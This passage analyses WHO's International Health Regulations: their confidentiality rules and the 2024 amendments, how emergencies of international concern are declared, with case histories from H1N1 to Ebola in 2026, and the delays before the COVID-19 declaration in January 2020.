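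It is harder to show that confidentiality is why countries in the Americas report more. Their laboratories may have improved, or they may have come to value PAHO's help. Comparing the present rules with the old ones can't isolate the effect of confidentiality either, because the 2005 revision changed much else at the same time.

### The case against it

While WHO keeps a report to itself, other countries do not know to look for unusual pneumonias, ask patients about recent travel or check their stocks of protective equipment. Confidential postings only partly solve this, because they go to officials and not to the doctors and nurses who are likely to see the first imported case. The hospital staff who credited WHO's public advisory during SARS could not have read a posting on a restricted website.

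The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the most prominent criticism of the rules, in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). WHO's member states had called for the review in May 2020, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, helped lead the panel. The panel contrasted how fast digital information travels with how slowly reports are handled under the Regulations. It criticised the Regulations' "step-by-step confidentiality and verification requirements" and their emphasis on what WHO and governments should not do, in a passage that appears in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

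The panel recommended that WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without seeking the government's approval, according to a PreventionWeb summary. Clark told reporters that "sensitivities about sovereignty should surely not delay alerting the world", and she also wanted WHO to have fast, guaranteed access to investigate outbreaks, according to The World's *Panel suggests WHO should have more power to stop pandemics* (2021).

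The proposal was narrower than a return to the old weekly bulletin, because it covered only outbreaks that might become pandemics. A government with a routine cholera outbreak would have had little to fear from it. But nobody can tell at first whether the disease behind an unexplained cluster, like the one in Varenia, has pandemic potential, so officials could not predict whether WHO would publish their report. The uncertainty would be greatest for the reports WHO most wants to receive early.

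Confidentiality can also damage trust in WHO. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* notes that a decision to use or not use a particular channel can prompt speculation about political pressure. People who learn that WHO knew of an outbreak for a week without announcing it cannot easily tell whether it was following Article 11 or protecting a powerful member state.

On balance, the argument for keeping a report confidential is strongest in the first days, when the report may well be mistaken and WHO can learn a lot by asking questions. It weakens as evidence accumulates, and once WHO has good reason to think that a dangerous disease is passing between people, warning other countries is probably worth losing some future reports. The present conditions for disclosure do not quite follow that logic. Only the PHEIC condition, which sets a high bar, refers directly to how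 likely or severe the danger is. Short of that, WHO has to argue from capacity, travel or the nature of the hazard.

### What governments proposed and what they accepted

Several governments proposed amendments to make it easier for WHO to share information. WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) lists their proposals, and the final text followed in 2024.

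| Issue | 2005 rule | Main proposal | Adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government does not accept WHO's help | WHO "may" tell other governments | WHO "shall" tell them immediately, and 48 hours without acceptance counts as refusal (United States) | WHO "should" tell them, with no deadline |
| Releasing a government's report | Only under a release condition or by agreement | WHO may also release it whenever it decides that other governments need it to assess the risk (United States, New Zealand, Malaysia) | No new condition |
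| Before release | WHO consults the government | WHO only informs the government (United States, New Zealand) | No change |
| Publishing a report once the event is publicly known | WHO "may" publish | WHO "shall" publish (United States, Malaysia) | No change |

The proposed new release condition would have mattered most. If WHO could release any report it thought other governments needed, it would rarely need the existing conditions, and a reporting government's protection would depend almost entirely on WHO's discretion. The United States and India each proposed that WHO account to the Assembly every year for its information sharing, including any reports it had passed on without verification, which would have put some check on this wider power.

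Even these proposals did not go as far as the Independent Panel's recommendations on telling the public. The American and Malaysian change to Article 11(4) would have required WHO to publish in some circumstances, but still only when other information about the event was already public. No proposed amendment to the article would have let WHO be the first to publish what a government had notified it of.

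Malaysia also proposed forbidding governments from using the shared information for "conflict and violence purposes". A report of an outbreak can reveal that an army is weakened or a health system is overwhelmed, so a government may have military as well as economic reasons to keep it secret. The Assembly did not adopt this proposal either.

Phelan and Gostin attribute the modest outcome to concerns about sovereignty. Governments understood the value of early reports but were reluctant to accept new binding duties or give WHO more power over information about their own territory. Sophie Harman, a professor of international politics, had predicted in 2021 that member states would not entirely welcome the panel's ideas. Gostin, who served on the expert committee that reviewed the amendments, told Ravelo that the draft also contained no duty to admit independent or WHO scientists. He linked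 this to fears in the United States that the new rules would violate its sovereignty. The United States had proposed the strongest rules on sharing but later rejected the 2024 amendments.

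## Who declares an international health emergency, and by what test?

The Director-General of WHO decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Article 12 of the Regulations requires the Director-General to consult the government concerned and consider outside experts' advice, but neither can block a declaration. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries and "potentially require" a coordinated international response. Directors-General have declared nine emergencies under this test since 2009. Critics thought the first was excessive and have accused WHO of acting too late in several others.

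### From assessment to declaration

Suppose the Varenian pneumonia has filled two hospitals and a passenger has carried it abroad. The Director-General must first conclude, from WHO's own assessment, that a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is under way. Article 12 of the International Health Regulations sets no deadline for this conclusion.

The Director-General must then consult Varenia's government. If it agrees that the event is a PHEIC, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee which temporary recommendations (the non-binding advice to governments that comes with a PHEIC) to issue. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, and the Director-General then decides. Varenia can therefore delay a decision by two days plus the time it takes to convene the committee, which can be short. WHO held the first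 committee meeting, on H1N1 influenza (swine flu) in 2009, by teleconference within 48 hours of deciding to call it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

Until 2026, Directors-General always convened the committee before declaring an emergency. For Ebola in May 2026, the Director-General consulted the two affected governments, declared the emergency and then convened the committee (WHO, 2026). The second paragraph of Article 12 seems to allow this where the governments agree, though the fourth paragraph lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider.

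Under Article 48, the Director-General picks the committee's members, mainly from a roster to which each government may name one expert. The members should have the expertise the event calls for and represent a fair geographical spread, and at least one should be nominated by an affected country. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* lists 16 members, including a chair from Nigeria and others from Fiji, Japan and Brazil.

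Article 49 governs the meeting. The Director-General supplies the agenda, the evidence and any recommendations WHO proposes to issue. Affected governments may present their case but cannot ask for a postponement to do so. The committee elects its own chair and writes a brief summary report. The Director-General then makes the final decision. He or she sends it to all governments, with the committee's views and a list of its members, and then informs the public. The same procedure applies to ending an emergency, and an affected government may propose that one be ended.

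The Regulations do not specify whether the Emergency Committee should vote or seek consensus. They expressly allow members of the Review Committee, a separate expert body that studies how the Regulations are working, to attach a dissent to its report. They contain no such provision for the Emergency Committee, though the 2024 amendments placed that committee under WHO's general rules for expert panels.

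### How much the test leaves open

The Regulations do not define "extraordinary". A disease might qualify because it is new, because it has appeared somewhere new, because it kills many of the people it infects, or because it threatens a campaign to eradicate it. The threat to eradication was part of the case for declaring polio an emergency in 2014. The committee was still renewing that emergency in 2023, although the situation was no longer very unusual.

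The definition does not specify how large the risk to other countries must be, or whether it must extend beyond immediate neighbours. The phrase "potentially require" is even looser, because almost any serious outbreak near a border might eventually need a coordinated response. Read literally, it would make emergencies common, but committees have often read it more strictly.

Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider five things when applying the test:

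- information from the affected governments,
- the decision instrument, with its four questions,
- the committee's advice,
- scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information, and
- the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic.

It does not rank them, and the risk of interference with traffic could count for or against a declaration. Under the decision instrument, a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions is a reason for a government to notify WHO. By the same logic, that risk would be a reason to declare a PHEIC, because WHO could then formally advise countries against restrictions. But a Director-General might hold back for fear that the declaration would itself provoke restrictions.

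### The nine declarations

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) gives many of the dates up to January 2020. The dates of first notice are the least precise, particularly for polio and mpox in 2024, because both diseases had circulated for decades before the upsurges that led to a declaration.

| Emergency | WHO's first notice | First committee meeting | Declaration |
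|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 |
| Polio | No single date; transmission rose from late 2013 | 28–29 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 |
| Ebola, West Africa | By 23 March 2014 | 6–7 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 |
| Zika and related neurological disorders | By December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 |
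| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22–23 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 |
| Mpox, many countries | May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 |
| Mpox, mainly Africa | No single date | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | By 15 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 |

In seven of the nine cases, WHO declared an emergency within eight days of the committee's first meeting. In the other two, the Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2018 and mpox in 2022, the committee at first advised against a declaration. When WHO has been slow, the delay has more often come before the committee first met.

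Committees have also considered events that were never declared emergencies. Mullen and colleagues list three up to early 2020: Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which a committee discussed at ten meetings between 2013 and 2015; yellow fever in 2016; and a smaller Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018.

### H1N1 influenza, 2009

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared H1N1 an emergency on the day the committee first met, about a month after the first cases were discovered. The committee acknowledged that it needed more information about the virus, and its published statement was only 217 words long.

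Most infections proved mild. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and pushing governments into buying vaccine that many of them never used. WHO drew more criticism because it was reluctant to name the committee's members, though it now names them routinely.

Much of the anger was about WHO's decision in June 2009 to move H1N1 to the top of a separate scale of pandemic phases that it has since abandoned. WHO had declared the PHEIC while the outbreak was still at phase 3, the level for animal viruses that infect people but do not yet spread well between them. Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, cite this as a sign of inconsistency.

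A PHEIC requires only a risk of international spread, however, and a new influenza strain that laboratories had found in both Mexico and the United States plainly posed one. The test does not require severe disease, and nobody could have measured severity well in April 2009. The declaration was reasonable given what Chan knew then. Keeping it in force until 10 August 2010 is easier to criticise, because by then doctors had known for months that the illness was usually mild.

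### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

WHO published the official notification of Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014. The virus spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone, but Chan did not convene an Emergency Committee until 6 August, by which time Nigeria had cases too. At its first meeting, the committee found that the outbreak met all three parts of the test, and Chan declared an emergency the day after the meeting ended. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

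International commissions later condemned WHO for waiting about four months after the disease crossed a border to declare an emergency. Some critics suspected that WHO had acted only once wealthy countries felt threatened. It is hard to say how many deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented, because it would not by itself have supplied doctors or treatment beds.

The committee was not responsible for the delay, since nobody had asked for its advice. The 48-hour limit did not prevent the delay either, because it applies only after the Director-General has concluded that there is a PHEIC. The Director-General has no deadline for considering the question or reaching that conclusion.

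*Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (Heath, 2016) blames WHO's troubles over swine flu and Ebola on a mismatch between its expertise and the decisions it has to make. Governments trust WHO for its scientific knowledge, but declaring an emergency is partly a political decision, and WHO has to make it before the science is clear. As a result, WHO can make decisions that it can't justify on either scientific or political grounds. One of Heath's remedies is "forced dissent", which would build disagreement into the procedure.

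### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2018–2019

The next large Ebola outbreak began in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. The committee advised against a PHEIC at three meetings, in October 2018 and in April and June 2019. At the first two, it rated the risk of spread within the country and the region as high, but thought the disease unlikely to spread beyond the bordering countries. It did not explain why spread to a bordering country would not count as a risk to other countries.

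By the third meeting, on 14 June, Ebola had reached Uganda. The committee called the outbreak extraordinary, accepted that the Ugandan cases counted as international spread, and urged other countries to provide more money and support. But it concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria. Members had debated at length how a declaration might affect the response, including any unintended consequences, and doubted that formal temporary recommendations would improve the response.

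The committee changed its advice on 17 July, after a patient tested positive in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people. It had advised against a PHEIC when Ebola entered another country, but supported one once the disease reached another city within Congo. Goma is a busy transport hub near the Rwandan border, so the danger had certainly grown. But the test requires only a risk to other countries, which the committee had already acknowledged in June. The committee also hoped that a declaration would make the world "take notice", which is not part of the test.

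There was a serious reason for caution about declaring an emergency. Countries might have responded by closing their borders, which could have cut off staff and supplies and made the outbreak harder to control. Mullen and colleagues accept that this fear was legitimate, but argue that the Regulations do not authorize the committee to weigh political and social consequences. They think WHO should address unjustified restrictions separately.

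Their approach also makes a refusal easier to interpret. If a committee sometimes advises against a declaration because it fears how governments will react, those governments can't tell whether a refusal means the danger is small.

### Mpox, 2022

In 2022 mpox, a relative of smallpox that causes fever and painful sores, spread to many countries that had never had an outbreak. The committee advised against a PHEIC in June, noting that few patients had been severely ill or needed hospital care. It met again in July, but its members could not agree. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decided that the outbreak met all three criteria and declared an emergency on 23 July.

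Hemmat and colleagues describe this as the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee. That may be slightly too strong, because the committee had not reached a consensus in July for Tedros to overrule. Still, the decision showed that the Director-General's final say was more than a formality.

Tedros was also Director-General during the 2018–2019 Ebola outbreak and could have declared an emergency without the committee's support. Each decision not to declare one was legally his. Directors-General rarely depart from the committee's advice, probably in part because they could not then share the blame with independent experts if things went wrong.

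### What studies of the committees have found

Mullen and colleagues examined all 66 statements that Emergency Committees had issued on nine events between 2009 and early 2020. They recorded which of the three criteria each statement mentioned or implied and what reasons it gave. They found that committees often failed to explain which criteria an event had met and interpreted each criterion differently from one event to the next.

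For H1N1 and Zika, committees treated ignorance about the virus as a reason to call the event extraordinary. The MERS virus was also new and poorly understood, and in 2015 it infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38, but the MERS committee never called the event extraordinary. The Zika committee recommended a PHEIC in its first statement without mentioning a risk of international spread or a need for a coordinated response. The yellow fever committee recommended against a PHEIC, even though its statements indicated both.

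Committees were equally inconsistent about coordination. For H1N1, polio and West African Ebola, they accepted that it was enough for the event to require a coordinated response. In the smaller Congolese outbreak of 2018, the committee wanted the whole international community to support the response, but advised against a PHEIC partly because the existing response was "rapid and comprehensive". By that reasoning, a country that responds well to an outbreak makes a declaration less likely. That may be sensible, but it is not an obvious reading of "potentially require".

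Hemmat and colleagues extended the analysis to 101 statements on ten events, up to November 2023. One researcher coded the statements without a fixed list of categories, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes. They found the same inconsistency but also some improvement. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards. The 2022 mpox statements were the first to discuss all three criteria in substance and to set out members' disagreements.

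The two studies disagree about the first statement, on H1N1. Mullen and colleagues report that the committee considered the outbreak extraordinary, while Hemmat and colleagues report that it declared the emergency without explicitly mentioning that criterion. The difference may arise because Mullen and colleagues also counted criteria that a statement only implied. Since the two teams read the same 217 words so differently, some of the apparent inconsistency may come from terse drafting. Both teams left out press conferences and had no access to the private discussions, where members may have reasoned more carefully than they wrote.

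Lawyers have raised similar concerns. *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argued that WHO had not properly applied the legal test to COVID-19.

The main reply is that no formula could fit every outbreak. Influenza spreads through the air, Zika mainly through mosquitoes and Ebola through contact with body fluids. Even Hemmat and colleagues, who want a standard interpretation of the criteria, concede that each emergency involves different considerations. Strict consistency could also repeat old mistakes. A committee that felt bound by the MERS decisions might have hesitated even longer over COVID-19.

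This argument is good against numerical thresholds but weaker against most of what Mullen and colleagues ask for. They want every statement to address all three criteria, give the evidence for each and explain how the committee interpreted them. They also want to add legal experts to the committees. A committee could do all this and still judge each outbreak on its merits, and the mpox statements suggest that this is feasible.

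Reasons that fall outside the test are harder to deal with. Hemmat and colleagues object that committees have cited the need for global attention, which is not one of the criteria. But *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), a committee member's account, describes alerting countries with weak health systems as one purpose of a declaration. Experts will ask whether an alarm would serve its purpose. If the criteria don't allow for that question, members may disguise their answer as a finding about risk or coordination.

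### An alarm that is either on or off

A PHEIC had no levels under the 2005 rules. *The when is less important than the what* (Fan, Cash and colleagues, 2023) calls the PHEIC a blunt instrument that presents outbreaks as "something to either ignore or panic over". In January 2020, the COVID-19 committee complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice, and Tedros said he would prefer an intermediate level.

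In a borderline case, a committee has to choose between the strongest alert available and no formal alert. The choice is less stark than critics suggest, because WHO can still warn governments through its confidential website or the public through Disease Outbreak News. But those channels attract much less attention, and WHO can issue temporary recommendations only if it has declared a PHEIC.

Fan and colleagues propose a graded scale modelled on the five categories for hurricanes. It would reflect how a disease spreads, whether people without symptoms can pass it on, and how uncertain the evidence is. WHO could move an outbreak up or down the scale as it learned more, and governments and lenders could tie particular measures or funds to each level.

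One weakness of the comparison with hurricanes is that forecasters can measure the wind speed they use to classify a hurricane, whereas in the first week of the Varenian outbreak nobody would know how the disease spread or what share of patients it killed. A category assigned then would be little more than a judgement. Governments might also impose travel bans at the second level instead of waiting for the fourth. Fan and colleagues admit that tiered systems are imperfect.

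Still, an intermediate alert would have helped with at least some of the disputed decisions. The committee that met in June 2019 thought the Congolese outbreak was extraordinary and wanted more international help, but feared the effects of declaring a full emergency. It could have used an intermediate alert to call the outbreak extraordinary and ask for help, without denying that the outbreak met the test for a full emergency.

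### What governments changed in 2024

In 2024 governments did add a level, but they put it above the PHEIC. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of health systems in those countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so; and
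- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

After finding that an event is a PHEIC, the Director-General must use the same factors to consider whether it is also a pandemic emergency. An international chemical poisoning could be a PHEIC but never a pandemic emergency, because it is not communicable. The Director-General first applied the new test to Ebola in May 2026 and found that the outbreak did not meet it.

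Governments rejected a lower "early action alert" for events that needed WHO's recommendations but did not amount to a PHEIC. This left the original complaint largely unanswered, because a level above the PHEIC does not help a committee that hesitates to recommend a PHEIC. Committees may find a PHEIC easier to recommend now that it is no longer WHO's most serious alert, but one declaration under the new rules is not enough to tell.

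The new definition may also cause further arguments. Hemmat and colleagues point out that its first condition, wide geographical spread, overlaps with the existing PHEIC criterion on international spread. They warn that the old inconsistencies could get worse if WHO does not explain how the two differ.

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejection once they had it. The other four (Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States) appear to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. Nine parties are still under the older text, so some of the eleven have apparently accepted the changes since.

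A country that rejects the amendments stays in the PHEIC system, because the older text already contains it. It is less clear what a pandemic emergency would mean for a country that never accepted that category. The practical difference may be small, because WHO's temporary recommendations are not binding.

### Africa CDC's declaration, August 2024

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, declared its own emergency over mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO. The slow response to Ebola in West Africa had hastened the agency's creation in 2016, and in 2022 it gained the power to declare a "public health emergency of continental security". The mpox declaration was its first use of that power. Jean Kaseya, who led the agency, said Africa had to act for itself and not rely on WHO.

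The announcement may have made it harder for WHO to refuse, though WHO had probably begun assembling its 16-member committee before Africa CDC acted. Nicaise Ndembi, whom WHO lists as an adviser to its committee, had also served on the group that advised Africa CDC the day before.

Africa CDC's statute neither defines a continental emergency nor sets criteria for one, so its 20 advisers wrote their own. They defined it as a significant event that poses a risk to other countries and requires immediate action across the continent. They assessed mpox under nine headings, which included public fear and economic and social impact. Africa CDC could therefore openly weigh some considerations that critics want WHO's committees to leave out. But a future group of advisers could just as easily replace the criteria.

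*From PHEIC to PHECs* welcomes the power to declare a continental emergency as a pivotal development for Africa, and cites long-standing criticism of how WHO's committees choose their members and apply their criteria. This power gives African governments another way to call for help when WHO hesitates, but it doesn't guarantee that help will come. Neither organisation has enough money or staff of its own to supply vaccines, tests and treatment quickly across the continent.

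Governments could also be confused if one organisation declared an emergency and the other refused. That did not happen with mpox. Africa CDC and WHO's African office issued a joint response plan with a single budget in September 2024, and WHO ended its emergency on 5 September 2025.

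## Why did the COVID-19 declaration come only on 30 January 2020?

WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared a PHEIC thirty days later. Verifying the outbreak accounts for at most five of those days. For the first three weeks, Chinese authorities held back much of what they knew about the virus, and WHO neither criticised them publicly nor convened an Emergency Committee. The committee was split when it met on 22 and 23 January. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until the committee agreed a week later.

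### From the first alerts to the declaration

Most of the dates below come from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response and from a timeline that WHO (2020) published in June. For events that the Chinese government did not announce at the time, the main source is the Associated Press article *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), which draws on internal documents, dozens of interviews and leaked recordings of WHO meetings.

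| Date | In China and other countries | At WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | A Wuhan hospital reports unexplained pneumonias; a commercial laboratory has most of the virus's genome | Not yet aware |
| 30–31 December | Wuhan's health commission alerts hospitals, then publishes a bulletin on 27 cases | Hears of the outbreak |
| 1–3 January | Government laboratories decode the genome; Beijing forbids them to publish | Asks China for information; China replies on 3 January |
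| 5 January | Wuhan reports 59 cases | Alerts governments and the public |
| 8–9 January | The *Wall Street Journal* reports a new coronavirus; state media confirm it | Announces the new virus |
| 11–12 January | A Shanghai laboratory publishes the genome; government laboratories follow | Receives the genome |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first case outside China | Announces the Thai case |
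| 14 January | China's top health official privately orders preparations for a pandemic | Calls limited spread between people possible, but unproven |
| 20–21 January | Chinese experts confirm spread between people | Sends its first team to Wuhan |
| 22–23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown | Emergency Committee splits |
| 27–28 January | Tedros meets President Xi Jinping in Beijing | Secures agreement on an expert mission |
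| 30 January | Laboratories have confirmed 7,818 cases worldwide | Declares a PHEIC |

WHO heard of the outbreak within four days of the hospital's report. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises a Chinese government white paper that dates the report to 27 December. On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, and news of them soon leaked. By the next day WHO had heard of the outbreak in three ways. Taiwan's disease-control agency saw the news and emailed WHO to ask for more information. ProMED posted a machine translation of a Chinese business site's report, and WHO's scanning system picked up the post. WHO's office in China noticed the commission's public bulletin.

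None of these was a notification from the Chinese government. WHO (2020) obscured this at first by writing in a notice of 12 January that its China office "was informed" of the cluster on 31 December, which sounds as if China had reported it. According to the later timeline, the office found the bulletin on the commission's website.

Several causes of delay overlapped, so the periods below add up to more than thirty days.

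| Cause | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| WHO checked the first reports with China before alerting governments | 31 December–5 January | 5 days |
| Chinese authorities withheld the full genome | 2–11 January | 9 days |
| Chinese authorities kept their pandemic preparations private | 14–20 January | 6 days |
| WHO treated spread between people as unproven | 5–19 January | 14 days |
| WHO did not convene the committee after the Thai case | 13–22 January | 9 days |
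| The committee did not agree, and had no lower alert to recommend | 22–30 January | 8 days |

### Verification

WHO asked China for information on 1 January, repeated the request on 2 January and made a formal request for verification under Article 10 on 3 January. China replied on 3 January with initial details of 44 cases. The reply met the 24-hour limit if the limit ran from the formal request, but not if it ran from the first request two days earlier. If WHO had made the formal request on 1 January, it would have been clear when the 24 hours began.

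On 5 January WHO posted details of the cluster for all governments on its confidential site and published a Disease Outbreak News report the same day. The confidentiality rules in Article 11 had little effect, because Wuhan had already published a bulletin. Chinese officials wanted to approve information before WHO passed it to other countries, but Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, told colleagues that WHO could not agree to this.

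Some governments acted before WHO's alert. Thailand began screening passengers from Wuhan on 3 January, and South Korea tightened border checks the same day, according to WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020). By 20 January Thailand had screened more than 18,000 passengers and crew on 116 flights. Public news rather than a confidential notice probably prompted these early measures.

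WHO completed its checks and alerted every government within five days, and the more damaging delays came afterwards. The Independent Panel's criticism of step-by-step verification therefore fits this outbreak less well than it might fit others.

### What Chinese authorities held back

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the virus's whole genome by 2 January. The next day China's National Health Commission secretly ordered laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to designated institutes, and forbade them to publish anything about the virus without permission. Two more government laboratories had the sequence by 5 January.

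On the same day, Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, finished decoding the virus's genome. His laboratory warned the commission that the virus resembled SARS and was probably infectious through the airways. On 6 January, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) raised its emergency response to the second-highest level. It did not announce this publicly (Oxford University Press, 2024), and many of its own staff did not know.

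Zhang's team published the genome on 11 January. The authorities temporarily closed his laboratory the next day, while the three government laboratories hurried to publish their own sequences. According to the Associated Press, around 600 people caught the virus during the week when all three had the full sequence but had not published it, which roughly tripled the total number of infections.

The delay also made it harder to confirm that the virus had left China. On 8 January airport officers in Thailand stopped a woman from Wuhan who had a fever. By the next day a university laboratory had decoded part of the virus's genome, but it had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. The scientists could not show that she had the Wuhan virus until Zhang's team published its sequence. Evidence of international spread is one of the conditions that let WHO release a confidential report, and in this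 case that evidence depended on data that another government was withholding.

Chinese officials said they had restricted the laboratories' work for safety, and had assigned the genome to four laboratories to ensure accurate results. They had some reason for care, because some Chinese scientists had wrongly blamed SARS on the bacterium chlamydia. But three government laboratories had the sequence by 5 January, so the need for accuracy does not explain the following week's delay very well. Several people familiar with China CDC said its researchers wanted to publish first, because the agency promoted staff partly on their papers.

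WHO needed information about patients even more than it needed the genome. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the new virus on 8 January, WHO's emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, complained that WHO still had no breakdown of cases by age, sex or place, and no chart of when people had fallen ill. Without these it could not tell how fast the disease was spreading. China supplied a more complete list of cases on 16 January, but WHO was still struggling to get detailed data late in the month.

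Local censorship kept some of this information from Beijing's own experts, misleading China CDC as well as WHO. Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, on 3 January for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*. The city reported no new infections for nearly two weeks, and this apparent lull helped persuade some China CDC researchers that the virus did not spread easily between people.

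In a closed teleconference on 14 January, China's top health official called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS and told the provinces to prepare for a pandemic. But officials still said publicly that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a prominent doctor who had led a team to Wuhan, announced on national television that the virus was passing between people.

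Ryan told colleagues that China was providing the minimum that international law required, so WHO could do little. China may in fact have provided less than that. Article 6 requires governments to keep sending laboratory results after notifying WHO of an event, and Chinese government laboratories had identified a new coronavirus a week before WHO announced it. China could answer that it had replied to a verification request and had not made a notification, but it would then have to explain why a new and unexplained pneumonia did not require one.

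A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the Associated Press story totally untrue (Cadell and Lee, 2020, *China rejects report that it delayed COVID-19 information sharing with WHO*). Xi said that China had always informed WHO and other countries "in a most timely fashion". This claim is hard to reconcile with the dates on which the laboratories decoded and published the genome.

Later evidence suggests that the genome may have been available even sooner. KFF Health News' *Researchers Mapped Covid Virus 2 Weeks Before China Disclosed To World* reports that American congressional investigators obtained documents showing that Chinese researchers had mapped the virus in late December, at least two weeks before China disclosed details. In June 2025, WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients,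 details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. These gaps matter most for determining where the virus came from, but the sequences might also show how far it had spread by early January.

### What WHO said in private and in public

On 5 January WHO said there was no evidence of significant spread between people. On 12 January it said that no health workers had caught the disease. On 14 January Maria Van Kerkhove, an epidemiologist at WHO, told reporters that limited spread between people was certainly possible. Within hours WHO tweeted that Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of it.

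Both statements could be true, since something can be possible without clear evidence for it. But readers could easily take the tweet to mean that the virus probably did not spread between people. On 19 January, WHO's regional office reported evidence of limited spread, and on 21 January it said it was "very clear" that at least some was occurring. By then sixteen health workers in Wuhan had caught the virus, though WHO still did not have detailed information about how.

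The Associated Press recordings show far more anxiety inside WHO. In the week of 6 January, Van Kerkhove told colleagues, "We're going on very minimal information." Galea complained that China was giving WHO information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Another official said learning of the new virus from a newspaper made WHO look "doubly, incredibly stupid".

Ryan feared a repeat of SARS, when WHO had endlessly asked China for updates, and wanted WHO to press harder. He said the Democratic Republic of the Congo had not withheld data as China had. He also argued that an independent WHO analysis would help protect China. Without one, nobody would know how readily the virus spread between people and "other countries will take action accordingly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020).

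In public, WHO repeatedly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately" and praised its transparency. While Tedros was visiting Beijing, a senior colleague told a private meeting that the trip might lead to a great deal of communication from China or none at all. On 29 January, after the visit, Tedros called China's commitment "incredible". When he declared the emergency the next day, he thanked China again and did not mention the difficulty of getting data.

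Some of the praise was sincere, as WHO's experts thought Chinese scientists had done very well to identify a new virus within days, a task that had taken months during SARS. The recordings also suggest that officials praised the government to coax more information out of it. They worried about losing access to the country and getting Chinese scientists into trouble.

Public health experts told Health Policy Watch that praising China was probably the only way for WHO to get the data (*WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*). Adam Kamradt-Scott, a professor of global health, told the Associated Press that WHO might have lost its place in China altogether if it had pushed too hard. But he also thought Tedros had gone too far in praising China and had damaged WHO's credibility.

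WHO chose not to rebuke China publicly, although it had rebuked Tanzania in September 2019 for withholding details of a possible Ebola outbreak. Ryan mentioned the Tanzanian case in January 2020 and told colleagues that WHO had to be consistent. The same tactic might have failed with China, which is much more powerful than Tanzania.

WHO's praise of China did not clearly gain it much access or information. China agreed on 28 January to admit an international team, gave final approval for its advance party on 9 February, and received the full mission a week later. PBS reported that information was still sparse throughout February. Nobody can know whether public criticism would have led China to share more data or none at all.

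WHO's praise of China also misled the people WHO was supposed to warn. A health minister who heard that China was sharing everything immediately would reasonably assume that WHO had the data to judge the risk. If WHO then reported no clear evidence of spread, the minister might conclude that somebody had looked properly and found none. WHO could have stated plainly which data it lacked without criticising China.

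The people who leaked the recordings may have chosen the most embarrassing parts. WHO officials also declined to answer questions without the audio or transcripts, which the Associated Press withheld to protect its sources. Still, the recordings undermine the Trump administration's claim that WHO colluded with China to hide the outbreak, because WHO officials were trying to get information they did not have.

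### The split committee

A case in Thailand on 13 January showed that the new virus could cross borders, but the Emergency Committee did not meet until 22 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found it unclear why the committee had not met sooner (*Second report on progress*, 2021). MEAWW's *How did China and WHO fail to control Covid-19?* reproduces the passage.

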